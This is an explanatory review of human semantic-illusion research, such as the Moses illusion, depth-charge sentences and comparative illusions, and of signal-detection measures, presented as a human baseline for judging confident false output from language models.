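# Human semantic illusions as a baseline for judging AI confabulation

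## What is compared when AI errors are set beside human ones

A semantic illusion occurs when someone fails to notice that a word or statement is false or senseless, despite knowing enough to notice it. In the standard example, most people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two", including people who know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described the effect in 1981, and for decades it interested mainly researchers on memory and reading. It now has a second use, as a baseline for judging large language models, which also produce fluent, confident statements that are false. Anyone who calls these errors alarming, inhuman or tolerable is comparing them with some idea of how well people do, and experiments on people can replace that idea with measurements.

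Sarah Constantin made an early version of the comparison in a February 2019 essay about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI had just announced. Constantin found that the published samples, including a fake press release and fake homework, looked normal to anyone who skimmed them but did not make sense when read closely. In one sample, a herd of unicorns had one horn each and then four. In an imitation of Tolkien, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. In another sample, tissue from John F. Kennedy's upper chest was used to reconstruct his brain.

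She argued that a skimming reader takes in style, genre and a few evocative words, and that GPT-2's text passed because it had all of these. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong with it even when she asked them to look for flaws. She cited the economist Robin Hanson's claim that much of what people say and write, from small talk to student essays, consists of words that usually go together, with little structure underneath. She also recalled job applicants who nearly all seemed bright in conversation, though most could not solve a simple maths problem. She concluded that a writer, human or machine, can fool an inattentive reader without being able to tell whether an argument makes sense.

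Constantin's essay claims that humans are not general intelligences when they are not concentrating, a state that the same person moves in and out of. For example, she read a GPT-2 sample on Spanish history with interest and found it absurd, but a sample on video games, which bore her, looked fine. She did not say that people lack general intelligence or that GPT-2 had it, and she denied that GPT-2 wrote at a human level. She also thought effortful reasoning was mostly beyond machine learning, which was a fair view in 2019 but is now out of date.

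This evidence is thin, since it comes from introspection and a handful of acquaintances. One commenter suggested that readers may instead take in the contradiction and repair it automatically, the way they overlook a doubled "the". For the Moses question, this explanation has some support. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes earlier reading-time measurements in which people spent, if anything, longer on the false word when they missed the error than when they caught it, so they had read the word. This may not hold for someone skimming a full page.

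### The terms

An anomaly is a false, contradictory or senseless element in a question or text. Missing it counts as a semantic illusion only if the reader had the knowledge to catch it. Somebody who has never heard of Noah and answers "two" has made an ordinary mistake. A proper experiment therefore includes a knowledge check. In one experiment, Kamas and colleagues asked people afterwards, "Who brought two animals of each kind into the Ark?", and analysed only the questions whose follow-up the person answered correctly, which were about 76% of the total.

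The anomaly can be something other than a wrong fact. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds acceptable but has no coherent meaning. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) treats it as a language illusion, which is any sentence that systematically leads people to accept a grammatical error, a senseless element or a misreading.

Confabulation is giving a fluent, confident but unfounded answer without intending to deceive. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the term to Korsakoff's descriptions of patients with amnesia. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes a patient called Henry who said he had been married for four months, when it was thirty years, and then explained his four children by saying he had adopted them. Bortolotti argues for defining confabulation by its lack of grounds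 rather than its falsehood, since an invented answer can be true by luck. Similarly, a citation that a model made up is unfounded even if a matching paper turns out to exist.

AI researchers mostly call false or unsupported output "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and a language model has no senses. They prefer "confabulation", as does the US standards agency NIST in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* objects in turn that "confabulation" presumes agency and a stance towards truth that models lack. That is a good objection to using the word as an explanation, but the word can still describe behaviour. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, say that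 patients and models behave alike but that the mechanisms are fundamentally different.

Technical papers define these words more narrowly, and their definitions conflict. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that, given the same question about a cancer drug's target, sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Yarin Gal, with the 2024 paper, gives the word almost the opposite meaning. It calls a confident error a confabulation if none of the rewordings, instructions or sampling settings tried produces the right answer, and a semantic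 illusion if any of them does. The drug example would be a confabulation under the 2024 definition and a semantic illusion under the 2026 one.

Kim and colleagues also use "semantic illusion" more broadly than psychologists do. Their definition doesn't require an anomaly in the question, but it still describes a failure to use knowledge that was there. Their audit of papers with "hallucination" in the title found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. A hallucination score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers defined the word.

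The two remaining kinds are false-premise questions and nonsense questions. A false-premise question assumes something untrue, as do the Moses question and de Boer and colleagues' example, a request to explain why vaccines cause autism. A nonsense question, such as "How much does Wednesday weigh?", is deliberately written so that no answer could be right. Taken literally, the Moses question has no right answer either, but the same question about Noah does, so a listener who silently swaps the names can give a sensible reply. A listener can't make the Wednesday question answerable with a similar swap.

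### Three comparisons

A comparison of AI and human errors may involve any of three pairs of things, and human evidence about one pair is often useless for another.

The comparison may be between how a model and a person read the same faulty question. The relevant human evidence comes from studies of questions containing false words and of sentences and passages that do not make sense. Both people and models need a knowledge check, because a model that cannot say who built the ark has not fallen for an illusion. Studies reviewed in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that models have trouble identifying and refuting false premises, and that they agreed with false health claims more often when the question presupposed those claims more strongly. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) cites the Moses illusion as a human bias with a clear parallel in language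 models. It argues that an isolated failure is weak evidence that a capacity is missing, since people who fail the Moses question do know the story.

A comparison may also concern how models and people invent answers. In these cases the answerer lacks the knowledge or cannot reach it, and the question itself may be sound. The relevant human evidence includes clinical and everyday confabulation, as well as experiments that ask people unanswerable questions. In a study of everyday confabulation by Nisbett and Wilson, which Bortolotti discusses, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings, tended to take the rightmost pair, and then explained the choice by features such as softness or colour. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) deliberately collects inventions from people answering questions to which they do not know the answer. One person, asked about a type of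 American retirement account, made up a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts at 65, all in correct financial vocabulary. Such a collection shows what human inventions look like, but not how often people would rather say "I don't know", because everyone in it gave an answer.

The remaining case is a person reading faulty text that a model wrote. Here the person is the safeguard, so the relevant measure is how often readers miss errors, not how the model's errors compare with human ones. NIST describes the danger as users believing false content, often because of its confident tone, and gives the example of a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis from a confabulated patient summary. Constantin's observations concern this case, as do studies of how readers handle senseless passages and random text. The Moses experiments are only partly useful here. Someone who has just been told that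 some of the questions contain errors is likely to be more alert than someone skimming a page, and a reader of AI text often lacks the knowledge to catch the error at all, in which case missing it is not a semantic illusion.

Comparisons of human and AI errors can easily confuse one kind of error with another. Constantin's samples are evidence about readers, but the idea she takes from Hanson is about how people produce talk. De Boer and colleagues list the Moses question among the conditions under which models confabulate. Yet a person who answers "two" has no gap in memory to fill, and "two" is the correct answer to the same question about Noah. Counting that answer as invention uses evidence about careless reading to settle a question about missing knowledge.

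### Hits, false alarms and the two numbers behind them

A comparison needs to count false alarms as well as the share of anomalies caught. McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* explains the possible outcomes with a radiologist looking for tumours. Seeing a tumour that is there is a hit, and overlooking it is a miss. Seeing one that is not there is a false alarm, and correctly finding nothing is a correct rejection. The same four outcomes apply to anomalies in questions and texts. A reader who objects to every sentence has a perfect hit rate but also raises a false alarm on every sound sentence, so the hit rate alone doesn't show whether a reader can tell the two apart.

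*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the standard way to separate skill from readiness to object. In this model, every question gives the reader some feeling of wrongness, and the reader objects when that feeling passes a threshold. The feeling is stronger on average for anomalous questions than for normal ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them.

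d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reader with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, which means good discrimination and no bias either way. A reader with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms also has a d′ of 2, but a c of 1. The second reader catches far fewer anomalies because they are more reluctant to object, but they are just as good at telling anomalies from normal sentences. A d′ of 0 means no ability to discriminate, and a negative c means a readiness to object.

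Kamas and colleagues applied this analysis to the Moses illusion. Half of their students had to answer each question, or say "can't say" if it was distorted. The other half only had to press a button marked "distorted" or "normal".

| Task | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question or say "can't say" | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| Only judge whether it is distorted | 62% | 11% | 1.5 | 0.46 |

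Freeing students from having to answer mostly made them readier to object. They caught many more errors, but their false alarms also doubled. The d′ and c in the table are calculated from group averages. Kamas and colleagues computed related measures for each student, without assuming a bell curve, and found a clear difference in bias but no reliable difference in sensitivity.

The answering group's results also show why "miss" must be defined carefully. Participants failed to report 60% of the distortions, but they answered as if nothing were wrong in only 37% of cases. Most of the other misses were "don't know" responses. The 37% is therefore the right human figure to compare with a model's rate of false answers, rather than the 60%.

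The formulas assume that both kinds of item produce bell-shaped spreads of equal width, which yes-or-no answers cannot confirm. They also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which can easily happen with a short test. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction, which is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind, before calculating the rates.

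Researchers now apply the same calculations to models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) counts refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Its main result, which resembles that of Kamas and colleagues, is that changing the instructions shifted models' readiness to refuse more than their ability to tell the requests apart. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that a model may hallucinate either because it lacks the knowledge or because its threshold is too "liberal". "Liberal" here means ready to assert things, so the same model would look conservative, with a positive c, in a test of spotting anomalies. False alarms are a problem for models as well, and *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that weak checking of premises makes ordinary question answering worse.

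### The order of the judgements

Researchers have to choose the human figure first, because the right one depends on which of the three comparisons they are making, and careful testing later can't make up for a figure from the wrong task. They then need to give people and the model the same items, the same instructions and the same freedom to object. The test should mix sound items with faulty ones and check whether both people and the model have the relevant knowledge. It is worth asking whether the model's errors are unlike human ones only after these steps, since a difference in instructions alone may produce a gap in scores.

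Planning how people will check the output comes last because it requires knowing both how often the model errs on the work in question and how often readers miss errors in that kind of text. If ten statements in a hundred are false and readers miss four in ten of those, four false statements in every hundred get through. A miss rate from one-line questions about the ark is unsuitable for this calculation if readers will be checking forty-page summaries.

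## How often people miss a false word in a question

In the first of three experiments in Erickson and Mattson's 1981 paper, people were warned that some questions might be unanswerable, then read the questions aloud from a computer screen and answered as fast as they could. Four of the questions contained a false word. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people answered 52.3% of these questions as if they were sound, despite knowing enough to object. This percentage is an illusion rate, which, unlike the miss rate, does not count "don't know" as a failure.

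Erickson and Mattson suspected that a question beginning "How many animals" draws attention away from the name. For their second experiment they turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and people circled "true", "false" or "I don't know" in a booklet. The illusion rate fell to 26.5%. *The how and the when of semantic illusions* (Fernandes, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) describes their third experiment, which varied the false name. People missed the error about as often with Adam or Abraham, who also appear in the Old Testament, as with Moses, but not with Nixon.

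The 52% figure comes from only four questions, and illusion rates vary widely between questions. *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis (Büttner, 2002), gives the results for false words that Erickson and Mattson chose because they sounded like the right ones. The average illusion rate was 13.5%, but the individual rates were 0%, 0%, 1% and 53%, so one question accounted for nearly all of the average.

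Büttner's thesis also tabulates these experiments from 1981 to 2001. Most entries agree with other reports. Those for Kamas and colleagues match the published paper, and Speckmann and Unkelbach quote the same rates for Erickson and Mattson's first two experiments. For the third, they give 52.3% for names related in meaning, but Büttner gives 33% to 36%. The first experiment's result was also 52.3%, so Speckmann and Unkelbach's figure for the third may be a copying error.

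### What raises and lowers the rate

People miss a false word more often when it is close in meaning to the right one. Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) showed this with Dutch statements that varied in how closely the false name was related to the true one. Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) created the closeness artificially by having people memorise pairs that linked a concept from a statement to the false name, as if learning "ark, Moses". People who had memorised these pairs accepted the false statement more often.

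To study focus, Brédart and Modolo (1988) gave French speakers statements that stressed either the false word ("It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark") or something else ("It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark"). Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) asked Dutch participants to judge whether questions were accurately phrased, with instructions that stressed either accuracy alone or both accuracy and speed.

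| Study | Task | More illusions | Fewer illusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erickson and Mattson | Answer questions or judge statements | Questions: 52.3% | Statements: 26.5% |
| Brédart and Modolo | Judge statements | Another word in focus: 34.1% | False word in focus: 9.2% |
| Van Oostendorp and de Mul | Judge statements | Closely related name: 29% | Less related name: 16% |
| Van Oostendorp and Kok | Judge statements with closely related names | After memorising the pair: 44% | Without memorising: 30% |
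| Van Jaarsveld and colleagues | Judge whether questions are accurately phrased | Speed and accuracy stressed: 32.9% | Accuracy stressed: 18.3% |

All of these experiments included a knowledge check, so ignorance does not explain the differences. Some of the improvements may be less impressive than they look, because van Jaarsveld and colleagues' participants also objected to more questions that contained no false word when the instructions stressed accuracy.

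When Erickson and Mattson compared questions with statements, they changed several things at once, including the word order and the medium. Büttner later presented the same material in both forms and confirmed that questions produce more illusions. In the same series of experiments, sentence length and the position of the false word had no significant effect.

Whether people notice a false word can depend more on grammar than on the word's position in the sentence. Baker and Wagner (1987) used sentences such as one about bloodletting "with the aid of rats", where the right word is "leeches". People who read such sentences in short paragraphs caught 80% of the errors in main clauses but only 69% of those in subordinate clauses. When "and" joined the two halves of the sentence, so that neither was subordinate, people caught 78% to 79% of the errors in each half.

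Some studies report how often people answered correctly instead of the illusion rate. The two rates don't add up to 100%, because "don't know" also counts as incorrect. Hannon and Daneman (2001) varied how closely the false word was related to the correct one and how strongly the rest of the question suggested its topic. People were right on 68% of the questions when the relation and the context were both weak, and on 53% when both were strong. Most of the difference came from the closeness of the false word, which lowered the score by 11 or 12 percentage points when the context was held constant. A stronger context lowered it by only three or four.

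A false name can be harder to notice when it resembles the right one in sound as well as meaning. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, asked about the famous line that Louis Armstrong uttered when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted the question, though they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. In the "mega-Moses" illusion, the false name is similar in both sound and meaning. For example, Lyndon Johnson might replace Andrew Johnson, another president who took office after an assassination. People answered 91% of the questions correctly when the false name was unrelated to the right one, 70% when it was related in meaning, and 51% when it was related in both sound and meaning.

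These experiments didn't check whether participants knew the facts, so some wrong answers probably reflect ignorance. Büttner also doubts that sound alone explains the Armstrong case. Both Armstrongs were famous Americans, and the surname fits a question about the first moon landing with either first name.

### Why people overlook a word they have read

People seem to miss the error even when they take in the false word. Erickson and Mattson tested the simplest explanation, that people never take it in, by having them read the questions aloud, and the illusion survived. Shafto and MacKay's participants listened to each question while following a written copy with gaps, and repeated the words that filled the gaps, including the false name. Reading a word aloud does not prove that someone has processed its meaning, but the reading times mentioned earlier also suggest that people take in the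 false word, since those who missed an error did not hurry past it. As Büttner notes, the argument from reading times assumes that the time people spend on a word reflects how much they process it.

Another possibility is that people take in "Moses" but fail to recall the right fact. Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested this by having people study the facts beforehand. Someone might read that Clark Kent becomes Superman when he changes in a phone booth, and later be asked about him changing in a toll booth. Studying the facts made people faster and better at answering questions, but it had little effect on the illusion. Across two experiments, the illusion rate was 31% for studied facts and 35% for unstudied ones.

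Reder and Kusbit concluded that people take in the question and retrieve the fact, but compare the two only loosely. This is the partial-matching account. Kamas and colleagues describe how it could work:

- The words of the question activate related concepts in memory, and the activation converges on a stored story, in this case the story of the ark.
- The mind accepts the question if its terms overlap enough with that story. The required amount of overlap varies with the situation.
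- Moses passes because he shares many features with Noah. Both are bearded old men from the Bible, and both have stories that involve water.
- Nixon has no link to the story. Activation is limited, so the share that goes to Nixon is lost to the story, and the match fails.

This account explains why closeness in meaning has such a large effect and why memorising a false pairing makes the illusion stronger. It also gives a reason for the mind to work this way, since questions seldom repeat the wording in which someone learned a fact, and a memory that required exact matches would often find nothing. Kamas and colleagues cite the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria's patient S., who remembered things exactly as he had encountered them and had trouble recognising faces because people's expressions kept changing.

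Shafto and MacKay propose a different mechanism. As Fernandes and colleagues explain it, activation spreads from "Moses" to "Noah" through the features they share, and "ark" and "animals" add more. Noah ends up more active than Moses, so the listener effectively understands the question as one about Noah. People would then be replacing the wrong name without realising it, rather than accepting it as close enough, as the partial-matching view holds. The experiments described here do not clearly show which view is right, because both predict more illusions when the words have more in common.

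The case for partial matching was originally made by ruling out alternatives, so its strength depends on whether all of them were considered. Fernandes and colleagues observe that none of the main theories explains why instructions, typeface and individual differences in memory also change how often people miss the false word. Mata, Ferreira and Reis (2013), in *A process-dissociation analysis of semantic illusions*, treat detection as the product of two processes, a deliberate check of the sentence against memory and an automatic impression of truth that comes from associations between the words. On their account, instructions and mental effort can affect detection even if the impression of truth remains.

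### Whether people notice the error and politely ignore it

Perhaps people notice the wrong name, realise that the speaker means Noah, and answer the intended question. People often do this in conversation, and if it explained the Moses illusion, they would not be missing the error.

Reder and Kusbit tested whether people normally notice a false word in a question and choose to ignore it. If so, reporting the error should be at least as easy as ignoring it. In the "literal" task, people had to answer "can't say" when a question contained a false word. In the "gist" task, they had to overlook small errors and answer anyway. The gist task was easier. In one experiment, people responded correctly 76% of the time in the gist task, compared with 57% in the literal task, and they were also faster.

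Speckmann and Unkelbach found this test incomplete because it assumes that people remember the instructions and follow them. They instead put the option to object on the screen with every question. People chose between the expected answer ("two"), a wrong answer ("three"), "can't say" and "don't know". In four experiments with 914 people in total, the illusion rate was between 39% and 53%. Participants had no reason to choose "two" out of politeness, since the experimenters had supplied the correct response and explained when to use it. Test-takers tend to avoid options like "none of the above", but Speckmann and Unkelbach think this tendency is too weak to explain the whole result.

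Politeness also doesn't easily explain why people fairly often accept false statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark." Someone judging whether a statement is true has no question to answer helpfully.

*Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people notice something wrong. People who fell for the illusion were less confident in their answers than people who correctly answered versions of the questions without the false word. They seem to have sensed a problem, but that is different from knowing that the name was wrong and not saying so, particularly as the instructions told them to reject impossible questions.

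These experiments rule out politeness as the main reason people fail to object when they know they should. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, where nobody has asked for objections and some people who answer "two" may well have noticed the mistake.

### Noticing more errors, or just objecting more

When Kamas and colleagues did not require people to answer the questions, people seemed to detect false words better, but mostly because they were more willing to object. In other experiments, the researchers tried to draw attention to the critical word. In one, people first studied sentences such as "NOAH took two animals of each kind into the ark". The illusion rate was 24% when the name was in capitals and 33% when "TWO" was. But with the name in capitals, people also rejected slightly more of the sound questions, and their ability to tell false questions from sound ones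 did not differ reliably between the two conditions.

The next attempt put MOSES in capitals in the question itself. People then caught 62% of the false words rather than 48%, but their false alarms rose from 4% to 9%. A repeat with a knowledge check gave similar results. Sensitivity improved slightly in both experiments, but people also became more willing to object whenever they saw capitals. Even with the false word in capitals, they answered about a quarter of the anomalous questions as if nothing were wrong. Telling people in advance that the capitals might help made no difference.

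People detected false words best when the question just before the critical one was about something Moses did and Noah did not. After answering "What sea did Moses part?", they caught 59% of the false words, compared with 47% after an unrelated question, and their false alarms did not rise. Answering "What religions study the story of Moses?", which would have the same answer for Noah, did not help. Kamas and colleagues infer that people compare features of words rather than whole words. The question about the sea brings out a difference between the two men, while printing Moses's name in capitals makes everything about him more prominent, including what he shares with Noah, so the match looks as good as before.

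These results cast doubt on Brédart and Modolo's much larger effect. Brédart and Modolo did not include true versions of the critical statements, such as "It was Noah who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", so their data cannot show how much of the drop from 34% to 9% came from greater readiness to say "false". But Kamas and colleagues had only 26 people in each group when they compared answering with judging, so their study could easily have missed a modest gain in sensitivity.

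### Money, time, warnings and expertise

Paying people for correct answers slightly reduces how often they fall for anomalous questions. In their third experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave some German students 30 cents for each correct answer and took away 30 cents for each wrong one, so a perfect score on all 40 questions earned €12. These students fell for an average of 8.1 of the 20 anomalous questions, compared with 9.6 for students who could not win or lose money. In the fourth experiment, the difference was smaller (7.5 against 8.2) and not statistically significant. The effect was significant when the two experiments were pooled, but mostly because paid students chose "don't know" more often, and the number of correct answers did not change. Speckmann and Unkelbach estimated that it cost about €4 to prevent one illusion.

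People catch somewhat more false words when they have more time. Beucler and colleagues gave 100 people 20 questions, half of them anomalous. People first answered each question within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then answered it again with no time limit. They got 20.4% of the anomalous questions right the first time and 35.9% the second. Some of the errors were not illusions, because people also chose "don't know" or an unrelated wrong answer. The illusion rate works out at about 68% for the first answers and 55% for the second.

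People answered each anomalous question twice, the second time after thinking. They were wrong both times on 62.9% of these questions, right both times on 19.2%, and wrong at first but right after thinking on 16.7%. So people often miss the error even after thinking carefully. Those who do catch it have often done so from the start, which suggests that careful thought isn't always necessary.

Beucler and colleagues warned participants that some questions were impossible to answer, such as one asking for the name of Barack Obama's oldest son, when Obama has no sons. Erickson and Mattson, Reder and Kusbit, and Speckmann and Unkelbach also warned their participants. Most of the published rates therefore come from people who were, at least in principle, looking out for errors. *Memory and the Moses illusion* found that people catch more errors when errors are more common. In many of these experiments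 half the questions contained an error, so people would probably miss more in material where errors are rare.

In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) found that experts did better at noticing errors in their own field but still missed some. Someone who checks text in their own subject therefore has an advantage, but may still miss statements they know to be false.

Several researchers have suggested that readers who sense trouble start reading more carefully. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite studies in which making the text harder to process, or exposing people to a "fishy" smell, reduced the illusion. Hsu and Kaiser's *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions* (2025) makes this suggestion less convincing. They added a typo to, or removed a word from, sentences that contained a false word. If noticing one problem made people read more carefully, they should have caught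 the false word more often. Instead, the extra error seemed to distract them from it, and the paper's three studies gave no clear evidence of deeper reading.

Studies disagree about whether people miss more false words when reading in a second language. Studies that Fernandes and colleagues review found more illusions among Dutch speakers when they worked in English, but a study of Italian speakers found no difference between Italian and German. Fernandes and colleagues tested speakers of Portuguese and German and found the illusion in both languages, whether people had learned their second language early or late.

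### What a knowledge check can and cannot show

Speckmann and Unkelbach measured how much it matters to check whether people know the correct answer. After the multiple-choice questions, they asked their American online participants open questions such as "Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?" People knew the answer 73% of the time. The illusion rate fell only from 54% to 52% when the other cases were excluded. So ignorance explains very little of the illusion on these familiar topics, though it could explain much more on obscure ones.

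Testing people's knowledge after the main test can give misleading results, because the false question can damage that knowledge. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, people who had seen a question with the false word later gave that word as the answer in 13.8% of cases, compared with 2.7% for people who had seen the correct version. Someone who answers "Moses" in the later check may have known before the main test that the answer was Noah, and excluding them would then remove a real illusion from the count.

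Beucler and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions from Speckmann and Unkelbach's set that most people in its knowledge check had answered correctly (83% on average). They also checked accuracy on the versions without a false word, which people answered correctly 92% of the time when there was no time limit. This approach avoids contaminating the test, but it cannot show whether a particular person knew a particular fact.

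### Choosing a figure

There is no general human rate for missing false words. The right figure depends first on what the model has to do:

- If it answers open questions and can object to them, the closest human illusion rates are about 30% to 40%, from Reder and Kusbit and from the ordinary conditions in Kamas and colleagues' experiments. Erickson and Mattson's 52% is higher but rests on four questions.
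- If it chooses from a list that includes an option to reject the question, Speckmann and Unkelbach's 39% to 53% is a better match, along with the 55% that Beucler and colleagues' participants reached without a time limit.
- If it judges statements, the rates are mostly between 10% and 35%, depending on how close the false word is to the right one and where the sentence puts its focus.

A model that can reason at length before answering should be compared with people who had unlimited time, rather than people who had only five seconds and had to remember a pattern. The miss rate is more useful than the illusion rate for estimating what human checkers will let through, because a checker who says "don't know" also lets the error through.

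All of these figures also depend on how researchers chose their questions. Kamas and colleagues picked false words that resembled the right ones, and Beucler and colleagues dropped a question partly because too many people caught its error. The rate of about 40% therefore applies to false words that psychologists selected for being easy to miss, not to those people meet in everyday life. If a benchmark for models uses more obvious errors, comparing its scores with these rates will make the model look better than it should, and the only good remedy is to give people the same questions.

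Counting false alarms, or rejections of sound questions, can reverse the ranking of two groups. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment, German students rejected 39% of the anomalous questions and 11% of the sound ones. In the second, American online workers rejected only about 32% of the anomalous questions, but just 2% of the sound ones. The Americans therefore had the higher illusion rate but were better at telling anomalous questions from sound ones, with a d′ of about 1.5 against 1.0 for the Germans, calculated from these averages. A model could likewise do better than either group on one measure and worse on the other. The two groups answered partly different questions and saw different wording for the option to object, so these results are weak evidence about the groups themselves.

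## How often people accept sentences and passages that do not make sense

People need to know who built the ark to object to the Moses question. Other questions and texts have parts that conflict or add up to nonsense, even though they contain no false fact, so anyone who understands the words could in principle notice the problem. The conflict may be between two words, in the structure of a whole sentence, or between sentences some distance apart.

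Barton and Sanford (1993) studied a conflict between two words by asking people where to bury the survivors of a plane crash. In one experiment, they hid the question in a short questionnaire about social issues. They varied the type of crash, the grammatical voice of the question, and whether the crash came early or late in the sentence. Büttner lists the percentage of people who noticed the problem:

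| Version of the question | Plane crash | Bicycle crash |
|---|---|---|
| Passive voice, crash early | 26% | 80% |
| Active voice, crash early | 44% | 73% |
| Passive voice, crash late | 31% | 73% |
| Active voice, crash late | 46% | 93% |

On average, 80% of people noticed the problem with a question about burying the survivors of a bicycle crash, but only 37% noticed it when the crash involved a plane. The question is equally wrong in both cases, because survivors are alive. A plane crash brings death to mind, so a question about burial seems to fit and people look no further. This resembles partial matching in the Moses illusion, except that people match the question with a situation instead of a stored fact.

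In another experiment, people read a short paragraph before the question. When the question was about "survivors", 60% noticed the problem, but only 17.5% did when it was about people who were "injured", "wounded" or "maimed". These words imply that someone is alive without stating it. Some readers may have assumed that the injured people later died, so perhaps not everyone who raised no objection missed the problem. "Surviving injured" and similar phrases raised detection to 66%. Only 23% objected to burying the "surviving dead", although that phrase contradicts itself. "Dead" fits a question about burial so well that people seem to overlook "surviving".

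Everyone noticed the problem in a version of the question that drew attention to it, so people were able to see it. In the same experiment, 76% noticed it in the basic version, but only 49% did when the question came with information relevant to choosing a burial place. That information apparently distracted people from whether the question made sense.

A word that does not fit its context usually triggers an electrical response in the brain, called the N400, about 400 milliseconds later. *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness* found no N400 effect for hard-to-spot anomalies that suited the general context, such as "survivors" in a passage about a plane crash. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* found weak signs in eye movements and brain activity that people unconsciously register the anomalies they miss, but these findings need replication.

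### Sentences with no false word

Wason and Reich (1979) described a sentence that nearly everyone misreads: "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." People think it means that we should treat even trivial head injuries. Its literal meaning is the opposite, as a comparison with another sentence of the same form makes clear:

| Step | "No missile is too small to be banned" | "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" |
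|---|---|---|
| What the "too" phrase describes | Something so small that it escapes a ban | Something so trivial that it escapes being ignored |
| What "no" adds | No missile is small enough to escape a ban | No head injury is trivial enough to escape being ignored |
| Literal meaning | Ban every missile, however small | Ignore every head injury, however trivial |

Most people understand the missile sentence correctly, so they know how the construction works. The head-injury sentence is odd because "too trivial to be ignored" is backwards, since being trivial is normally a reason to ignore something, and because its advice is absurd. People seem to be thinking of "No head injury is too trivial to be treated."

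When Wason and Reich asked people to put such sentences in their own words, fewer than 10% got the head-injury sentence right. Natsopoulos (1985) repeated the study and found that alerting people to the oddity helped, but many still misread the sentence.

Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023), in *A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions*, asked 58 people to rate sentences of this kind for sense and good writing, from 1 to 7. Researchers call them "depth-charge" sentences, after bombs that sink for a while before they explode. There were 32 sets of sentences, each with four versions:

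| Example | Makes sense? | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Some head injuries are too severe to be ignored | Yes | 5.70 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | No | 4.54 |
| No head injury is too severe to be ignored | No | 4.09 |
| Some head injuries are too trivial to be ignored | No | 3.17 |

Two of these sentences contain the backwards phrase "too trivial to be ignored", and people rated the one that starts with "no" much higher than the one that starts with "some". The negative at the start therefore seems to make the problem harder to notice. These averages cannot show how many people misread the sentences, partly because each rating covers both sense and style.

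*How do linguistic illusions arise?* (Paape, 2024) provides something closer to a miss rate. 355 people judged whether they understood each sentence and whether it was correct. The depth-charge sentences included "No test is too difficult to fail", which is senseless because difficulty makes a test easier to fail. People chose "get it, correct" for more than 75% of these sentences, and responded almost identically to sensible versions such as "No test is so difficult that she would fail it". They had no time limit, and the instructions warned them about errors but also told them not to "overanalyze". The acceptance rate is well above the 30% to 55% typical of Moses-type questions without time pressure.

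The misreading seems to begin before the last word. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people completed "No head injury is too trivial to". They most often added a negative verb such as "ignore", and so produced the senseless sentence themselves. In the same series of experiments, people with better working memory slowed down at the difficult words but misread the sentences just as often. This is some evidence against the idea that people misread the sentences simply because they contain too many negatives to track.

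"More people have been to Russia than I have" fails for a different reason. "More people" begins a comparison between two numbers of people, so the reader expects a second group after "than", as in "More Brazilians made sandwiches than Americans did." But "I have" only indicates whether the speaker has been to Russia, so the sentence compares a number with a yes or no.

In *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans*, Cong and Rayz (2025) estimate people's acceptability ratings for such sentences from graphs in a 2018 study by Kelley. On a seven-point scale, normal comparisons scored about 6.5. Senseless ones scored about 5.5 with a plural ending ("than the Americans did") and about 4.5 with a singular one ("than the American did"). People are therefore partly sensitive to the problem but still rate the senseless versions above the middle of the scale.

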